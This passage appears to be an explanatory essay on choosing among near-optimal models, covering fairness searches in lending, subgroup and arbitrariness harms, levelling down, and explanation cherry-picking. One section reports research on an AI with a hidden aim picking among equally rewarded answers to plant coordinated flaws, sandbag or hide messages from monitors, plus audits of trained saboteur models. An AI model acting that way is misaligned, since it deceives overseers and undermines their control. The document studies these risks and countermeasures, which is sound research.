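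On German Credit, none of the reductions was significant. The chosen model was still the fairest in 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, and picking one of the 100 models at random would succeed in 1%. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and an initial gap that was tiny. These results are a reason for caution about the 46% reduction that Dai and colleagues calculated for German Credit, because they measured it on the same 1,000 people who would be used to pick the fairest model. They did test their methods on separate data, but from the Adult dataset.

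Even a firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against some scholars' proposal to punish firms that considered and rejected such a model.

### When to stop searching

A firm can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when it may stop. The firm first sets a threshold γ, the smallest expected reduction in the gap that would justify training another model. This is the cost of training one model divided by the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. After each model, it does the following:

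1. Let t be the number of models so far and u the smallest measured gap among them.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat u: p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)). Here δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong at some point in the search, such as 0.05.
3. Multiply p by u, since the gap can't fall by more than u.
4. Stop if the result is below γ.

Suppose the best gap so far is 5 points and γ is half a point. With δ = 0.05, the rule stops at the 70th model, when p falls just below 10%. This is cautious, because before the search begins, the chance that the 71st model will be the best of 71 is only 1 in 71. The limit has to be higher because it must hold after every model, so that the firm can check its results as it goes and stop at any time. The rule also allows for the possibility that the next improvement removes the whole gap. If the firm can assume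 that very fair models are no more common than slightly less fair ones, it can use u/2 in step 3 and stop at the 30th model.

The certificate means that, with probability at least 95%, training one more model with the same procedure would reduce the true gap by no more than γ on average. It doesn't mean that the firm has found the least discriminatory model, or that a different procedure or different data wouldn't do better. It also doesn't correct the selected model's measured gap, so the firm still needs a fresh test set.

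With limited test data, the guarantee also requires that chance inflates the selected model's measured fairness at least as much later in the search as earlier. Under this assumption, the true improvement from one more model is, on average, no larger than the measured improvement.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on Adult, on employment records from Alabama and on mortgage records from New York. They drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each. The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. Some of the variation in the gap may come from differences between the samples, and a real firm has only one dataset.

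After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. The rule generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and for longer still with logistic regression and the mortgage data. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but would cost more for lenders, who often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to produce less variation between models, and so less benefit from retraining.

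The rule can't be used to choose γ, and US authorities haven't given consistent guidance. In 2020 the federal housing department said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs" on a firm. In 2023 it said some increase in cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

### The law in late 2026

Federal regulators used to encourage lenders to search for less discriminatory algorithms. Executive Order 14281, issued on April 23, 2025, reversed that policy. According to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

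On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on fair lending, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21. The bureau had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

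It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation of the credit law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit challenging the bureau's rule, in federal court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

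The bureau's rule also covers only credit. Black and colleagues explain that, for employment, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII itself in 1991. Dai and colleagues argue that the executive order left the written law unchanged, so firms still risk liability.

State law can go further. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

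That objection is strongest against setting separate thresholds for each group, the method that closed the gap with the least loss of accuracy in Dai and colleagues' experiments. It is weaker against the random search that Laufer and colleagues tested, because the resulting model does not explicitly use an applicant's group to decide on their application. The firm needs to know applicants' groups only to compare finished models. But the gains from random search are smaller and less certain.

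## What can a search for fairness make worse?

When a model closes the gap between men and women and keeps its accuracy, some people within those groups may still be worse off. The gap and the accuracy are both measured using averages over large groups, which don't show these losses.

### Gaps between combinations of groups

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and 60 people in each group would repay.

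| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model approves 60% of men, of women, of Black applicants and of white applicants, so its approval gap is zero by sex and by race. But it approves 70% of Black men and only 50% of Black women, and every good borrower it refuses is a Black woman or a white man.

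*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a model approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

A firm can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by protected attributes, such as Black women over 50. They score unfairness to a group as its share of the population times the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For the Black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. Weighting by group size can understate serious harm to small groups. A group with 1% of applicants and an approval rate 50 points below the overall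 rate scores 0.005, the same as a group with 10% of applicants and a rate 5 points below.

The training method is a game between two algorithms. One looks for the group that the current model treats worst, and the other adjusts the model to reduce both its errors and its unfairness to the groups found so far. The algorithms repeat these steps, often thousands of times.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, tested this on four real datasets, using the false positive rate (how often a model wrongly gives a positive prediction). On every dataset except one on law students, models trained to be fair on each attribute separately were much less fair to groups defined by combinations of attributes than models trained with the new method. But making a model fairer on single attributes usually made it somewhat fairer to these combined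 groups too, so in these tests the ordinary search mostly left subgroup harm in place rather than creating it.

Removing the harm can take more slack than a firm wants to allow. On a dataset about violent crime in 1,994 US communities, the new method cut the worst unfairness score from 0.026 to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a group containing a tenth of the communities, that change in the score would mean cutting a difference of 26 percentage points to less than 5. On data about students' course performance, removing the unfairness completely raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points. Both results come from the training data.

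Recent studies suggest that fairness methods often fail subgroups. *FairSelect* (2026) found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and that many had no benefit or made subgroup disparities worse. Some combinations of methods did much better without reducing predictive performance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that 29.6% to 94.2% of apparent improvements, depending on the method, hid a wider gap or a worse result for the worst-off group. However, the group with the lowest accuracy often differed between the two models, so a lower minimum doesn't show that any particular group lost.

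Defenders of fairness searches can reply that these problems call for a better secondary objective, one that includes combinations of groups. To detect the harm, a firm needs to report the approval rate for every combination, which takes a lot of data. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average about 31 per combination. If every combination had a true approval rate of 50%, the lowest of the 32 observed rates would typically be almost 20 points below average by chance alone. The firm should therefore use fresh data to check any group that looks badly treated.

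### Decisions that depend on the random seed

Equal rates also don't determine which members of a group the model gets wrong. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 60 of each would repay. The lender trains ten models that differ only in their random seeds. Each model wrongly refuses 6 men and 6 women who would repay, and wrongly approves 4 men and 4 women who would default. Every model is therefore 90% accurate and approves 58% of each sex. But if no two models make the same mistake, each of the 200 applicants gets the wrong decision from exactly one model, so everyone's result depends on the seed.

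The group averages hide this because they reflect the number of mistakes but not which people they affect. On a chart of accuracy against fairness, all ten models would be at the same point. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that such sets of models exist for essentially any data if a model can take any form.

They also tested whether fairness methods increase disagreement in practice. They trained ten models with different seeds, applied a fairness method to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten. One dataset covered 50,000 Brazilian students and their exam results. They measured unfairness by averaging two gaps between racial groups, one in how often the model recognized good results and the other in how often it mistook poor results for good ones. This average fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy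 fell only from 67% to 66%.

With two of the fairness methods, scores became more consistent for about half of the students and much less consistent for the other half. In another test on student performance, the models mostly agreed before the fairness step. Afterward, roughly half of the students got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. Strict and mild fairness requirements increased disagreement by about the same amount.

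A fairness requirement can increase disagreement among the models that training actually returns, even though at a fixed slack it only removes models from the near-optimal set and so can't increase disagreement across the whole set. In Long and colleagues' simplest example, a model predicts success for everyone above a threshold, and the most accurate threshold has an unfairness of 0.15. Limiting unfairness to 0.10 excludes that threshold and leaves two others tied for the highest accuracy. Training then has two best models instead of one, and they disagree about everyone between the two thresholds.

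Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many fair models. In their experiments, averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data varied no more than single models had before the fairness step, and they remained fair. But there is no proof that an average of fair models will always be fair. One of the fairness methods also largely avoided the problem, producing models that agreed on 90% of people without averaging.

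Another reply is that changed decisions matter less when the right answer was uncertain. If someone has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, neither approving nor denying it is clearly wrong. Dai and colleagues ask whether arbitrariness does harm if it affects only such cases, but note that it could be unfair if, for example, decisions about women were less stable than decisions about men. They show how to calculate the probability that the decision about a person changes across the largest possible near-optimal set. A firm can estimate something similar by repeating its whole procedure, including the fairness step, with new seeds and comparing how often decisions change in each group.

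Long and colleagues applied fairness methods to existing models. They did not test what happens when a firm trains many ordinary models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, so it is unclear whether this search also increases disagreement.

### Closing a gap by taking from the better-off group

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it catches 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developers flag more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which raises detection in that group to 70% but causes more false alarms. They judge that going further would cause too many. They can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, until the system catches only 70% of their cancers too.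 This *levelling down* leaves ten more of every 100 white patients with cancer undetected and benefits no Black patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the usual goal of closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy encourages this, because both groups have borderline cases where reversing the decision loses little accuracy. In the earlier lending example, rejecting 25 men and approving 25 women added 5 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The lender could instead approve 50 more women and reject no men, but some of these women would be further from the threshold. If the expected number of mistakes per reversal rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over the first 25 women, it reaches 0.4 at the 50th. The total is then 10 added mistakes, or one percentage point of accuracy. With a slack of half a point, the lender cannot close the gap without rejecting some men.

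Whether those rejections count as levelling down depends on the lender's budget. If it can make only a fixed number of loans, some men have to lose theirs for more women to get one. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. Such losses are more likely in tasks like cancer detection, where catching one patient's illness doesn't require missing another's.

Keeping accuracy near its best rules out the most severe levelling down. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, a method that adjusts decision thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points overall and by a similar amount in every group. A slack of one or two points would exclude that model. But as the lending example shows, a small slack can also exclude models that help one group without hurting the other.

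A limit on accuracy gives even less protection when the harm is rare. If 1% of patients will develop cancer, a model that never flags anyone is 99% accurate, within one point of a perfect model. It catches none of the cancers in any group, so the gap in detection rates between groups is zero.

Levelling down also happens outside medicine. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Levelling down occasionally serves a good purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. They argue that developers of fairness methods rarely offer such a justification.

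*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system Meta uses to even out who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The system reduced the differences Meta had agreed to reduce, but it raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people. Tests with real ads showed that this can lead to levelling down. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), strong competition between advertisers made it best for the platform to show men fewer ads without showing women any more. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of ads the same prevented this.

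Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a fairness search require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, so that lowering one group's rate never helps to meet the requirement. On a census dataset for predicting income, they raised women's rate of positive predictions as high as an ordinary equal-rates method did, without lowering men's. This was more accurate than the equal-rates method but left a gap between men's and women's rates. Closing that gap without lowering men's rate reduced accuracy more.

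Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups. To detect levelling down, they should also give each group's own rate before and after the change, using a rate that reflects the harm, such as the share of cancers the system catches.

### When the same people lose every time

Disagreement between models can protect people when several firms make decisions about them. Suppose ten lenders each use a different one of the ten models described above. Each of the 120 good borrowers then gets nine offers and one refusal. If they all use the same model, 108 good borrowers get ten offers and 12 get none. Each lender's accuracy and fairness gap are the same either way.

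A search for fairness could make exclusion worse if firms with similar data all settle on the same fairest model, because they could then all refuse the same people. Averaging many models could have the same effect, although it makes each firm's decisions more consistent.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied how much of this exclusion is avoidable. When there are more qualified people than places, many different selections are equally useful. They call this *allocation multiplicity*. If n′ of n candidates are qualified, and a model fills k places with k′ qualified people, the number of selections that do equally well is

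C(n′, k′) · C(n − n′, k − k′)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places of which four go to qualified people, there are 15 × 4 = 60 such selections. With hundreds of candidates, the number is astronomical.

Near-optimal models cover only a small and unusual part of this range. They learn from the same kinds of records, so if the records make a qualified person look unsuitable, every model may give that person a low score. The usual rule is to select the k highest scores, so someone who ranks just below the cutoff in every model is always excluded. For example, if there are 250 places and every model ranks a person 260th, that person never gets one. Researchers also see only the models that their sampling method produces.

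Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital programme using partly synthetic patient data. One version had 1,000 patients and 250 places. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year, and 320 of them did. The researchers sampled near-optimal models in four ways, including retraining on resampled data and slightly changing a network's weights. About 88% of the places went to qualified patients, so roughly 219 of the 320 got in and 101 did not.

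Depending on the sampling method, 15% to 30% of qualified patients never got a place from any model. A typical model turned away about 32% of qualified patients, so between half and nearly all of the those it turned away were patients every other model rejected too. If the hospital could draw at random from all equally useful selections, each qualified patient would have about a 68% chance of a place in each draw, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing out ten times in a row.

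Having many different models did not prevent this. Retraining on resampled data gave 997 models that each produced a different selection, but any two of these selections still matched on a given patient 97% of the time, compared with 80% for two random selections of equal usefulness. Choosing the fairest of the sampled selections didn't solve the problem either. Depending on the sampling method, the Black patients in that selection still had 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. Averaging the models' predictions also produced a selection with more older patients than a random selection of equal usefulness.

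The comparison holds the models to a somewhat unfair standard, because nobody knows which selections are equally useful until the following year. When the hospital chooses, a qualified patient whose records show no sign of illness looks the same as a healthy one, so no hospital could offer the 68% chance without better information. With 320 qualified patients and 250 places, at least 70 must also miss out.

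Defenders can also point out that using several near-optimal models gives people more chances than using one. Jain and colleagues suggest lotteries that favour people with higher scores, or random choices among those near the cut-off. They found that the usefulness of the best-scoring selection and the 10,000th-best was within 0.01 on average. This supports lotteries less than it may seem to, because swapping one of the 100 people just above the cut-off for one of the 100 just below it gives 10,000 selections. Those selections are nearly identical, and none of them includes a patient whom every model ranks far down the list.

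To detect repeated exclusion, a firm can count the qualified people whom all of its near-optimal models would reject. A hospital can do this a year later, when it knows who became ill. A lender would find this harder because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records also don't show whether other lenders refused the same people, so checking that would require several lenders to pool their decisions.

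## Could a system use its free choices to hide harm?

Nobody intends the harm in the lending and hospital examples, but a system with its own aim could do harm on purpose by picking whichever of several equally good answers serves that aim. A firm could do something similar when choosing which facts about its model to show an auditor.

### A hidden aim across many tasks

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describe how a system could use its free choices to hide harm. They consider tasks like coding and research advice, where many answers are acceptable and no single bad answer is a catastrophe, but a pattern across many answers could be dangerous. For example, each program an AI writes may work, but together the programs may leave openings for a later attack.

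Let x be a task, y the system's answer, and R(x, y) the visible reward, between 0 and 1. The system's average reward must stay within ε of what a near-optimal agent gets. Pfau and Irving state two versions of what it might do with its remaining freedom:

- **Secret reward:** the system maximizes the average of another reward, S(x, y).
- **Information channel:** the system holds extra bits z that have nothing to do with the task, and chooses y so that the answer conveys as many of them as possible.

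The secret-reward version is the two-step procedure, except that the designer doesn't know the secondary objective. The channel version measures the system's freedom in bits. If a task has eight equally good answers, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A thousand such choices can carry up to 3,000 bits, enough for about 375 characters of plain text.

Pfau and Irving care mostly about secret rewards, but it is hard to prove anything about a reward nobody knows. The channel version doesn't mention S, and they argue that limiting the channel roughly limits secret rewards too. Suppose there are eight possible secret rewards, each favouring a different one of the eight answers. A system that could serve any of them at will could also send a 3-bit message by choosing which one to serve. A training method that makes such messages impossible therefore stops the system from serving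 these rewards at will.

The argument works only if the method rules out messages for every possible system. Observing that one system sends none isn't enough, because a system that always gives the same harmful answer conveys nothing about z but may still serve a secret reward perfectly.

A commenter objected to the example of an AI adviser that leaves out what researchers have overlooked. If people would recognize the gap once someone pointed it out, advice that mentions it should earn a higher reward. An AI that omits it is then *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, and better comparisons between answers could correct this. The authors replied that two cases remain: the explanation that would expose a flaw may be hard to find, and harm may build up over many steps that each look fine.

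Accuracy guarantees are also weaker when a system can choose where its errors fall. According to UK AISI's research agenda, guarantees in learning theory usually specify a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as random. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and only 100 of the questions matter. If the errors were random, about one would fall on an important question, but a system that chose where to err could get all 100 important questions wrong.

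### Why not choose at random?

A system that chose uniformly at random among the high-reward answers would not be exploitable, because its choice would depend only on the task and on chance. Suppose 100 programs earn full marks and two of them contain a hidden flaw. A system that favors the flaw can deliver it every time, while a random choice delivers it 2% of the time. Armstrong recommended random choice for siren worlds for a similar reason. Random choice keeps the system from favoring flawed programs but does not make them any rarer, so if 60 of the 100 programs were flawed, 60% of the answers would be too.

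*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, aim for something close to this by giving each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. A more common method is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for unpredictable output. Pfau and Irving see two obstacles to relying on such methods:

1. Finding the most random policy that still earns a high reward is intractable in most cases. A proof that this ideal policy is safe therefore says little about the policy that training actually reaches.
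2. Short of the ideal, a policy can become more random without becoming safer. Suppose a program has ten variables, each with four suitable names. Choosing the names at random adds 20 bits of entropy, whereas randomizing whether the program contains the flaw adds at most 1 bit. A system can collect most of the bonus and keep the flaw every time.

Experience with language models supports the first concern. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that an entropy bonus brought minimal gains in language models, although it helps considerably in robotics and games. In *Magistral* (2025), the same bonus let entropy fall on a mathematics dataset and made it rise too much on a dataset of mathematics and code. *FlowRL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to long chains of reasoning, because the bonus has little influence on those of more than 8,000 tokens. These experiments measured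 performance and variety and did not test for hidden aims.

Ordinary training can also move a system away from random choice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the push an answer receives depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a system gives two right answers 50% and 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the pushes on the right answers are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The more common right answer therefore increases its lead over the other, although both earn the same reward.

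The usual KL penalty doesn't make a policy choose evenly between equally rewarded answers either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal policy under this penalty keeps the starting model's odds between such answers. If the starting model prefers one to another by nine to one, the ideal policy does too, whatever the penalty's strength. If the starting model leaned towards answers that served a hidden aim, the ideal policy would therefore keep that leaning wherever the rewards were equal.

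Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, made a GFlowNet-style method stable on language models with up to 235 billion parameters. But its target policy also includes the starting model's probabilities, so it too would keep odds of nine to one. They add that identifying this target doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

Some corrections aim for an even spread. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its estimated probability. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training concentrated on one, while the corrected training covered all four. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

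It is unclear how much such corrections would help against hidden aims, because someone has to decide which differences between answers count. Sinha and colleagues estimate an answer's probability from how often it appears in a batch. If a batch contains 16 programs and no two have identical text, each appears once, so dividing by the frequency changes nothing. To even out the choice between flawed and sound programs, the designer would have to group them by whether they are flawed, which nobody can see.

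### A game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving propose training the system through a game instead. Alice is the system and Bob is her opponent. Each round goes as follows:

1. Bob sees the task and chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that his rule doesn't label evil.

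Bob's rule doesn't have to involve real harm. He wins by predicting what Alice will do, so she has to be unpredictable in every way his rules can describe. If she regularly leaves a certain kind of flaw in her programs, Bob can label that flaw evil and produce a program without it.

Suppose both players have unlimited computing power and every answer is either right or wrong. Bob's best strategy is to spare one right answer, chosen uniformly at random, and label the others evil. Alice wins only if she gives the spared answer. If there are three right answers and she gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, Bob can always spare the third, so she wins only 10% of the rounds. If she gives each a third of the time, she wins at least a third of the rounds whatever Bob does. Alice chooses uniformly among the right answers in the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither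 player can improve on alone.

Pfau and Irving begin by aiming only to ensure that at most half of Alice's answers are bad. To do this, they assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad answer were a good answer with subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the visible reward much.

We need a stronger assumption to guarantee that at least half the answers are good: each bad answer must have a good neighbour that it shares with no other bad answer. Suppose a program can contain any combination of three flaws. Only one of the eight possible versions is clean. All seven flawed versions are near it, but a version chosen uniformly at random will be flawed seven times in eight.

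With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same policy as an ideal entropy bonus, so its advantage has to come from limits on the players' computing power. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing by randomizing names. If short prompts can describe everything relevant to safety, the game might converge exponentially faster than an entropy bonus on individual tokens. But the game would miss any harm that no short prompt can pick out. Alice and Bob might also collude if they shared a hidden aim.

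### Does the game make a good system worse?

The main objection, raised by a commenter, is that Bob can use the opposite of any rule. Suppose his only two options are to label harmful answers evil or to label harmless answers evil. If Alice is always harmless, Bob labels harmless answers evil, produces a harmful answer with the same score, and wins every time. Her best strategy is to be harmful half the time, because any other proportion lets Bob win more than half the rounds. The game would then push a well-behaved system towards harm. The commenter saw no way to reduce Alice's harmful answers from half the time to almost never.

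The authors replied that Bob would have many more rules than these two, most of them unrelated to safety. They expect harmful answers to be a tiny share of high-reward answers, so a system that spreads its choices evenly would still be harmless almost all the time. Bob would also do better with narrow rules than with broad ones like "harmless". The commenter answered that this seems to bring back the ideal of complete randomness, which the restriction to short prompts was meant to avoid.

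The authors then distinguished three levels of safety that a developer might require, from weakest to strongest:

| Requirement | What it demands of Alice | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse | Her answers cover almost all the reasonable options, such as almost all the experiments worth proposing | Probably not too hard |
| No coordination | She can't easily choose flaws that all serve the same hidden aim across many tasks | Probably not too hard |
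| High stakes | The total probability of any harmful answer is low | Needs a very strong assumption, which they doubt holds for security flaws in code |

Preventing coordination may be enough when harm has to accumulate. Suppose each of 1,000 answers can push a research programme one unit towards a hidden aim or one unit away from it. A coordinated system moves it 1,000 units, while random pushes typically move it about 32 (√1,000), in either direction. But if one security flaw is enough to let an attacker in, scattering the flaws doesn't help. The objection therefore still holds where a single failure could be a disaster, and the game was not designed for such cases.

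The same commenter would rather keep the system close to what people would do.

### What experiments have shown

No one seems to have tested the game itself. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI lists several tasks on which it knows of no earlier work, including building a simple benchmark for exploitable search and testing whether GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties or diversity games prevent it. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI also asks whether one can prove that a system makes no "use" of its free choices.

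One author described a way to test the method. Researchers would first train a model on vulnerable code, so that it writes such code itself, and then train it with the game. If the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal in a reasonable number of steps, that would be good evidence that the method helps.

Subliminal learning is further evidence that seemingly free choices can carry information. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes came to love cats too, although nothing in the numbers referred to cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect in terms close to the channel version, with a trait z that passes through unrelated outputs y.

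Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. It is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), though transfer between different models is possible if the training questions cover a broad range. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Nobody had asked the teacher to send a message, so the experiments show that information can pass through such outputs but not that a system would choose to send it.

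Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a way to measure hidden messages. Older methods need a sample of text known to contain no hidden messages, which may not exist for a language model. Their measure instead compares how useful a text is to a reader who can decode it and to one who can't. If the text helps the first reader make much better decisions than the second, it may contain a hidden message. They write that language models are "beginning to show" the ability to hide messages.

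In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden aim, as a test case for audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Catching three out of three is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

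In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the trait or aim through instructions or training. None found a system that had developed a hidden aim by itself and pursued it by choosing among equally good answers.

### People who choose what the auditor sees

A firm can select an explanation that makes its model look fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies when an outsider could tell. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what change would have led the model to decide differently. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It is also true that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

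The lender had said it preferred explanations that change fewer facts. The explanation about sex changes one fact and the other changes two, so the lender broke its own rule. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as *cherry-picked* if the firm's models and methods could have produced another that ranks higher under the firm's real rule, with some fixed way of breaking ties. The definition assumes that the rule is sound and that the firm set it before seeing the explanations, but it doesn't judge whether the rule is fair.

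What an auditor can establish depends on what the firm discloses.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated code, data, models, random seeds and ranking rule | Whether the explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial | Some of these | Whether the explanation is consistent with the parts the firm disclosed |
| Explanations only | The explanations that people received | Very little |

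Even full access covers only the procedure the firm reports. Rerunning that procedure can confirm that it produces the explanation, but can't rule out that the firm tried others first.

Hinns and colleagues used the Adult census dataset to simulate a firm that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to change the person's facts by the smallest total distance, ten cases were enough to show that some explanations weren't the best available. When the rule was to change the fewest facts, many explanations tied, so the first ten cases showed nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 exposed the firm. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding no such case, and needs to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

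Looking for explanations of suspiciously poor quality also failed as a test for auditors who lack the firm's random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could use any fact and the other avoided the sensitive ones. The selective run changed fewer facts on average in 25 pairs, and so looked better. The method they used stops at the first explanation that works, so the seed often mattered more than the selection.

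Cherry-picking is also much easier to prove than to rule out. An auditor can prove it by finding one better explanation, but to clear a firm, the auditor must check every explanation it could have given, which is rarely feasible. If the auditor knows only that the firm used some model and some method, any explanation could be legitimate.

A simple model limits the explanations a firm can give. Suppose a firm says it uses a linear model, in which each fact adds to or subtracts from a score. If it tells women that earning more would have helped them and tells men that earning less would have, its account of its model is wrong.

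These experiments used an imaginary firm, so they show that selective explanation can escape detection, not how often real firms practise it. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should reduce firms' freedom in advance instead of trying to detect misuse afterwards. They recommend agreed random seeds, a stated computing budget, and industry-wide standards for what counts as the best explanation.

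## How can one choose within the set more safely?

Auditors can often establish little after a policy has been chosen, so most of the protection has to come from how the designer chooses it. The table compares five practices, some of which conflict. For example, one randomizes the choice and another makes it repeatable.

| Practice | What it can prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add requirements and tests first | Harms that someone thought to test for | Test cases and some of the secondary score | Experiments on harms that a test measures |
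| Weaken the selection | Heavy use of rare, harmful options | Much of the gain on the secondary objective | Proofs and small experiments |
| Keep several solutions | Errors that the solutions don't share | Computation and privacy | Experiments with trees, small networks and reward models |
| Make the choice repeatable | Surprises after retraining | Some reward and slower learning | Simulated control tasks and proofs |
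| Record the choice | Hidden searching | Staff time and some secrecy | Mostly argument |

### Add requirements before optimizing

A designer who suspects a particular harm can turn it into a requirement, remove the candidates that fail it, and then maximize the secondary objective. Suppose the delivery robot has a slack of 1 and may flatten at most two flower beds. Route 3 fails, so the human-likeness rule picks route 2, which flattens one bed instead of five. Human-likeness falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the designer had tested for damaged fences instead, route 3 would have passed and the rule would still have picked it.

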